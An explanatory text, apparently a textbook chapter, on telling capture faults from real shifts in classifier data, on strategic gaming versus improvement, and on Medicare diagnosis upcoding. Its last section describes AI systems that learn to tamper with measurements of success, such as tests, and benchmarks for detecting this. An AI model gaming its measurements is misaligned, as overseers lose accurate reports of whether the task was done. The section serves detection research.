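It makes sense to start with the easiest checks and with those that can isolate the capture process. In their 2025 proposal for system maps, Leest and colleagues also start inside the system, looking first for the subsystem where a shift began, then for the faulty component, and only then for an outside cause. They illustrate this order with a hypothetical company and have not tested it in practice. The steps below follow the same principle but add new measurements, which can settle cases that existing data cannot.

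1. Read the pipeline logs. List everything that changed shortly before the drop, including software versions, failed joins, device settings, the classifier itself and the rules for choosing and labelling test cases. Then check whether the drop is limited to the affected records. If accuracy or the flagged share changed only for rows with a failed join, the join is the main suspect. A matching date is weaker evidence, because a hospital may install a scanner in the same week that it starts admitting different patients. And an empty log does not rule out a fault, since dirt on a lens leaves no entry.

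2. Measure reference objects again. These are objects whose true values are known and have not changed, such as a test object for a scanner or a printed card for a camera. For a database, they can be test accounts with a scripted listening history. Suppose repeated readings of a test object vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 16 readings then has a standard error of 0.05, so a drift of 0.5 would be unmistakable. The reference object has to go through the whole capture process. In the Dutch pseudo-outbreak, an unused swab sent through the same procedure as a patient's could have exposed the contamination that the laboratory's controls missed.

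3. Capture the same cases both ways. If a hospital still has its old scanner, it can scan some patients on both machines. A company can send the same week's events through the old and new versions of its pipeline. Because the cases are identical, a consistent difference must come from the capture process. Running the classifier on both versions also shows whether the difference affects its answers. Where a second scan would expose patients to more radiation, engineers may be able to process the stored raw data with both versions of the software instead. This comparison can't detect a fault that affects both versions, and if the old equipment is gone, it may be impossible.

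4. Label a small random sample of current cases. The labels should come from evidence that does not depend on the suspect record, such as a biopsy. The sample must include cases that the classifier did not flag, or it will reveal nothing about misses. It should also not consist only of apparent errors, for the reason that Guo's figures make clear.

For the scanner example, the labelled sample would show one of these patterns:

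| | Before | The scanner drifted | More patients are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are sick | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Sick patients flagged | 84.1% | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| Healthy patients cleared | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% |

With 200 labelled patients, the estimated share of sick patients has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 50% from 75%. The estimated shares of correct answers among sick and healthy patients are less precise because each depends on only part of the sample. If 50 of the 200 patients are healthy, the margin for the share of healthy patients cleared is about 10 points.

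If the error rates have changed but the reference objects and paired captures show no difference, the disease may now look different, or a new illness may resemble it. The developers then need more labelled cases and will probably have to retrain the classifier.

An engineer can also test a repair safely on the labelled sample. Suppose 150 of the 200 patients are sick, but the engineer still believes that the scanner drifted and subtracts 0.5 from every reading. The classifier would miss about 22 more sick patients and clear only about 5 more healthy ones, so the engineer would see the mistake before it affected anyone's care.

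## When someone gains by altering the record

A job applicant who learns how a program sorts applications has a reason to change what they submit, whereas a scanner drifts for reasons unrelated to the classifier that reads its images. People make such changes only once they know about the classifier, so a test on applications from before then cannot include them. Research on these changes is called strategic classification.

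### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that filters job applicants partly by their open-source contributions, which are pieces of code that programmers publish for anyone to use. In their model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

Here f is the classifier's output, with higher values better for the applicant, and c is the time, money or effort the change requires.

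Gaming changes the classification but not the target. Improvement changes both. If contributing to open-source projects builds skill (contributions → skill), applicants who contribute more become better engineers. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more (skill → contributions), extra contributions leave an applicant's skill where it was. The improvement that a classifier causes is

I(f) = average of Y after people adapt to f − average of Y before

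Suppose 200 people apply to a company that accepts everyone with at least ten contributions. Eighty of the 100 who qualify are skilled, as are 20 of the 100 who don't. Once applicants learn the rule, the 100 who fell short all raise their contributions to ten.

| | Before | After, if skill → contributions | After, if contributions → skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepted | 100 | 200 | 200 |
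| Skilled applicants | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| I(f) | – | 0 | 0.3 |

The last column assumes that the two groups did not differ in other causes of skill, such as schooling. The applications look the same in both of the "after" columns, so the company can't tell from them which column describes its situation.

The extra contributions in this example are real. If they leave skill unchanged, they are an irrelevant world change, accurately recorded. An applicant who invents contributions makes a record change instead. Both are gaming, but they need different repairs. Checking the published code would expose invented contributions. If the contributions are real but weak evidence of skill, the company can only give them less weight.

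Miller and colleagues say that a classifier "incentivizes gaming" whenever I(f) is zero or negative. This label can mislead because it also covers a classifier that nobody reacts to, and one that makes some people better and others worse by the same amount. An evaluation is more informative if it reports how many people changed their features, how many improved and how many got worse.

### Why the list of features is not enough

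It is tempting to look for gaming by checking whether the classifier uses any features that do not cause the target. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. Let X be the amount a programmer practises, Y their skill and Z their score in a coding test, with Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise. (The names are added here for illustration.) The classifier uses only Z, which is an effect of skill and not a cause. Changing X by p and Z by q costs

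½ × (C₁₁p² + 2C₁₂pq + C₂₂q²), where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1

If C₁₂ is negative, changing both together costs less than the sum of the separate costs, perhaps because practice makes test preparation easier. When the classifier outputs Z, the best choice is p = −C₁₂ and q = C₁₁. Skill rises by as much as practice does, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

If C₁₁ = 1.25, C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = −0.5, people raise their practice by 0.5 and their score by 1.25, at a cost of 0.625. Raising the score by the same amount without practising more would cost 0.78. The classifier increases average skill by 0.5, although it does not use practice. If C₁₂ were +0.5, people would practise less and average skill would fall by 0.5.

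*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) shows that rewarding an effect of the target can be a good incentive even without this saving. In its model, practice raises skill, which in turn raises the test score. Suppose each unit of practice adds one unit of skill, and each unit of skill adds one point to the score. Suppose also that a person can raise practice by p and the score directly by q, as long as p² + q² ≤ 2. Putting all the effort into the score directly raises it by 1.41. Splitting the effort equally raises the score by 2 and skill by 1. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much effort the changes take and what effects they have, as well as which features the classifier uses.

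### Designing for improvement requires causal knowledge

Suppose we know which variables are directly related but not which way the arrows point. Suppose also that somebody has a procedure that takes data on a population and the cost of every change, and either finds a classifier with I(f) > 0 or correctly reports that there is none. Miller and colleagues prove that we could use this procedure to find the direction of every arrow:

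1. Pick two directly related variables, such as contributions and skill, and treat skill as the target.
2. Set the costs in the problem so that changing contributions is free and changing anything else costs more than any classification is worth.
3. Run the procedure. If it finds a classifier, changing contributions can raise skill, so the arrow points from contributions to skill. If it reports that there is none, the arrow points the other way.
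4. Repeat this for every other pair of directly related variables.

The proof assumes that some change to a cause always raises the average value of its effect. This can fail, for example if a change helps some people and harms others equally.

Designing for improvement is therefore at least as hard as finding the causal structure, which we generally can't determine from observational data alone. Miller and colleagues add that their results are "not hardness results per se", since experiments can supply the missing knowledge. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for every problem, so one particular classifier could still bring about improvement by luck.

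Accuracy on past applicants is therefore no evidence that a classifier encourages improvement. A developer who claims that it does should have causal evidence. For instance, the software company could pay a random half of a group of volunteers to contribute to open-source projects and later test everyone's skill.

Using a classifier can produce such evidence. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, describe a university in whose data school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them for the visit day. Cars then stop predicting success, and the next version of the model gives them less weight. If the university rewards grades, students will study, which helps them succeed there. In a simple linear model, Bechavod and colleagues prove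 that regular retraining eventually reveals which features affect the outcome. Retraining does not reveal them if people cheat, because cheating in an exam never improves anyone's knowledge, even when the exam measures something important.

Yan and colleagues go further by choosing a sequence of scoring rules to learn from how people respond. For one class of costs, their method finds the whole diagram in as many rounds as there are variables. But it assumes that people know the causal structure and that no hidden variable influences several of the others. Both methods also need to observe outcomes, which a real university sees only for the students it admits. And applicants in the early rounds are judged by a poor rule.

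### What goes wrong when all adaptation counts as gaming

Much early work on strategic classification assumed that people's true labels never change. An evaluator who makes this assumption compares the classifier's answers after people adapt with their labels from before, which is the corrupted-instance definition of error. In the hiring example, this gives an accuracy of 50% whether or not contributions build skill. If they do, the true accuracy is 80%.

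Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, explain the difference by separating two distribution shifts. They divide the features into causal ones, which affect the target, and correlative ones, which are related to it only through unrecorded causes.

- If the classifier uses only correlative features, people take their old labels with them when they adapt. Both the mix of features and the relation between features and labels change. Among applicants with at least ten contributions, the skilled share falls from 80% to 50%.
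- If it uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unrecorded causes, people's labels change along with their features. The skilled share in that group stays at 80%, and only the size of the group changes. This is a covariate shift.

A classifier that uses both types of feature faces a mixture of the two. Horowitz and Rosenfeld compared three ways of training on datasets about card fraud and spam, with simulated responses:

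| Training method | Card fraud: accuracy | Card fraud: net improvement | Spam: accuracy | Spam: net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores adaptation | 66.7% | 0.3 points | 75.4% | 0.4 points |
| Expects only gaming | 78.4% | 0.8 points | 84.0% | −7.2 points |
| Allows for changed labels | 86.6% | 10.2 points | 92.4% | 2.4 points |

On the spam data, the method designed only for gaming encouraged people to increase a feature that helps up to a point and then does harm. As a result, the true labels of 7.2% of people changed from positive to negative. The classifier was 91.2% accurate against the old labels but 84.0% accurate against the true labels after the change. Old labels can therefore make a classifier look better than it is, as well as worse. The researchers built this effect into the simulation, so the result shows that such a mistake is possible but isn't evidence that it is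 common.

On the card fraud data, people improved more with the method that allows for changed labels than with the one that expects only gaming, but they were worse off on average because adapting was a greater burden. The average benefit to a person minus that burden was −0.48 with the first method and −0.16 with the second.

To use the third method, someone must specify which features are causal. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately mislabeled some features, its accuracy fell slowly. Even with every feature mislabeled, it did no worse than the method that accounts only for gaming.

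### A model without the division into causal and correlative features

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, drop this division, arguing that the knowledge it requires is often unavailable. They assume instead that the original relation between features and labels, P(Y ∣ X), still holds after people adapt. Someone who moves from x to x′ gets a new label, drawn with the same probabilities as for people who were originally at x′. Only some of those who move improve, and nobody has to sort the features in advance.

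In the hiring example, this model predicts that 80% of the newcomers will be skilled, regardless of the direction of causation. That is correct if contributions build skill, but if they only reflect it, the true figure is 20%. Using the model therefore in effect assumes that contributions build skill. Shrivastava and colleagues list causal models that separate improvement from gaming as future work.

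Their experiments can't test the assumption either, because they drew the post-adaptation labels from a model fitted to the original data. Within those limits, training with improvement in mind had the lowest error on four of five datasets. On US census income data, its error was 6.4%, compared with 19.5% for a method that expects only gaming and 40.6% for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier led 4,091 people to change their features, of whom 1,330 improved. Training with improvement in mind led 2,640 people to change theirs, of whom 2,310 improved.

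Shrivastava and colleagues prove a more practical result for cases where P(Y ∣ X) is hard to estimate. Suppose a lender would use a threshold of 600 if nobody adapted, and borrowers find it worthwhile to raise their score by up to 40 points. If all such changes were gaming, the best threshold would be 640. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold lies between 600 and 640, and 640 is at least as accurate as 600. The higher threshold is therefore safer for the lender, but a borrower who already deserved a loan at 610 has to spend time or money to reach 640.

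### Sicker patients or more thorough coding

In American health insurance, billions of dollars depend on recorded diagnoses. Medicare, the public insurance system for older people, pays private plans a set amount for each member, which is higher for members with more recorded diagnoses. A formula turns the diagnoses into a risk score. A plan's average score can be high because its members are sicker or because it records more diagnoses for the same members.

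Comparing the average scores of private plans and traditional Medicare would mix up these two causes. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) instead tracked how the average score across a whole local market changed as more people joined private plans. Suppose 1,000 people have an average score of 1.00, and 200 of the healthier ones, averaging 0.80, move to private plans. If both systems record diagnoses the same way, the average for all 1,000 stays at 1.00, whoever moves. If private plans record enough extra diagnoses to raise their members' scores by 10%, the overall average rises to 1.016. Geruso and Layton concluded that private plans generate scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to providers.

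This design isolates a difference in how diagnoses are recorded without requiring knowledge of the patients' true health, but it can't show which record is closer to the truth. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, says that private plans may document illnesses more completely, that doctors in traditional Medicare may leave some out, and that some plans submit fraudulent diagnoses. It adds that the available data often can't separate these causes.

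MedPAC estimates that scores in private plans were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and projects a gap of 10% for 2026. Part of the fall comes from a new formula that reduces the effect of coding differences. By law, the government also cuts the scores by at least 5.9%, which leaves a gap of about 4% and extra payments of $22 billion. In 2024, eight organisations had scores more than 20% higher, while 16% of members were in plans whose coding raised scores by less than the legal cut removes. MedPAC attributes a further $57 billion to the selection of members who cost less than their scores predict, which reflects who enrols rather than how they are coded.

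The size of the coding effect is disputed. In *MedPAC*, a memo for an advocacy group for private plans, Buck (2026) cites leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, whose analysis puts the difference at only 1.5% to 2%. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* describes the insurance industry's campaign as an attempt to discredit MedPAC's findings.

Even if the average effect were certain, an auditor would still have to decide which plans to examine. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, show why the plans with the most diagnoses may be the wrong ones. In their example, a plan whose members have a true diagnosis rate of d\* reports the rate d that maximises

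d − λ(d − d\*)²

where λ measures its reluctance to game. The answer is d = d\* + 1/(2λ). A plan with a true rate of 5% and a λ of 10 reports 10%. A plan with a true rate of 12% and a λ of 30 reports 13.7%. The second plan reports more diagnoses but exaggerates by a third as much.

Nobody can calculate λ from the reported rate alone, because d\* is unknown. Chang and colleagues instead estimate how many diagnoses each plan would have reported for the same patients, and rank plans that would have reported more as more willing to game. In simulations with 20 plans whose members differed strongly from plan to plan, auditing the top seven in this ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A method that looks for unusual cases caught 52%. When members hardly differed between plans, their causal method had no advantage.

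The ranking is valid only if the data includes every relevant difference between patients and if gaming explains all the remaining differences in coding. These conditions are hard to meet with real data. Chang and colleagues used Medicare records to rank US states by how often healthcare providers newly recorded diabetes in 2019, adjusting for patients' characteristics and 2018 diagnoses. But the 2018 diagnoses may be exaggerated too, in which case adjusting for them hides some of the gaming. The ranking's strongest positive correlation with a measure of for-profit care was 0.29 (p = 0.036), which is weak evidence because they checked 104 state statistics, and about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

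As with a suspect scanner, auditors need independent evidence, perhaps laboratory results from before treatment began. If they checked only recorded diagnoses, they would find false additions in private plans but not omissions in traditional Medicare.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gaming" usually carries a moral judgement from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite Ziewitz (2019), who studied how people come to regard search engine optimisation as ethical or unethical, and Burrell and colleagues (2019), who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling the decisions an algorithm makes about them.

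Suppose a program keeps rejecting a skilled engineer because it does not recognise the name of her degree, so she changes her CV to use the standard term. Her skill has not changed, so this fits the definition of gaming. Yet the new CV is as truthful as the old one, and it corrects the program's error. If the employer made the program resistant to such changes, it would wrongly reject her again.

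The operator also chooses the target. A lender may count only repayment as improvement, but a borrower who repays by skipping meals might disagree. Chang and colleagues warn that individuals may be less able than powerful organisations to answer an accusation of gaming. They suggest running a detection method alongside existing audits for a while before anyone acts on its results.

The distinction is still useful because whether the target changed is a question of fact. The objection is to treating that fact as an overall judgment. An evaluation can avoid this by separately reporting whether the target changed, whether the new record is accurate, whether the final answer is right, and what the person gave up to make the change.

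### When an AI system could produce the appearance of success

An AI system can also gain from a misleading record. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding measured success, such as code that passes its tests, so a system might learn to affect the measurements instead of doing the task. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls this measurement tampering when it affects several measurements at once, and introduces four datasets for evaluating methods of detecting it.

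| Dataset | Fact to detect | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a simulated diamond is still there after a short program has run | Three checks of the vault |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets a profit target | An auditor's findings from three inquiries |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Three features of an edited version |
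| Function correctness | Whether a piece of code is correct | Five to ten test cases |

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. This imitates a situation where people understand what an AI system is doing early in its training but not later. The detector learns from the inputs and measurements in both parts, but it never receives the true answers for the untrusted part, which the researchers keep for scoring.

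Every measurement indicates success in both real and fake positives, but the task has succeeded only in the real ones. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor substitute. In the untrusted training data for the diamond task, 40% of cases are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and in the other half at least one measurement indicates failure. A detector that relies only on the measurements classifies 90% of these cases correctly, but it labels every fake as real. Its score for telling real from fake would be 0.5.

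The results from 2023 were mixed. On the diamond data, four detection methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers. On the stories and the text data, the best method learned from cases in which the measurements disagreed. It beat the baselines but did much worse than the detector trained on the true answers. On the code data, none of the new methods beat the baselines. The methods were early and the models were small even for the time, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of how well detection would work with current models.

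Some detectors scored below 0.5 on the stories, so they tended to rate fakes above real successes. They had learned a pattern from the trusted stories that was reversed in the untrusted ones. The trusted stories were simpler, just as the trusted functions in the code data had at most four lines. If a trusted set contains only easy cases, the evaluator faces a distribution shift on the hard cases, where the detector matters most.

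The datasets are also artificial. The researchers constructed the mismatches themselves rather than training an AI system to tamper. In the stories and the text data, the "true" answers are labels from the language model GPT-4 and may contain errors. Two of the datasets lack cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence, which the researchers consider a significant loss of realism.

Taking several measurements doesn't help if they all depend on the same faulty or altered source. An evaluator should therefore include some cases in which people establish the outcome in a way that the AI system could not have affected.

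The score for telling real from fake successes does not depend on how common the fakes are, so it is easy to compare between datasets. But it is not enough for deciding whether to rely on an alarm, because the share of alarms that are right falls as fakes become rarer. If a detector flags 90% of fake successes and 10% of real ones, and only 1% of apparent successes are fake, about 8% of its alarms are right.
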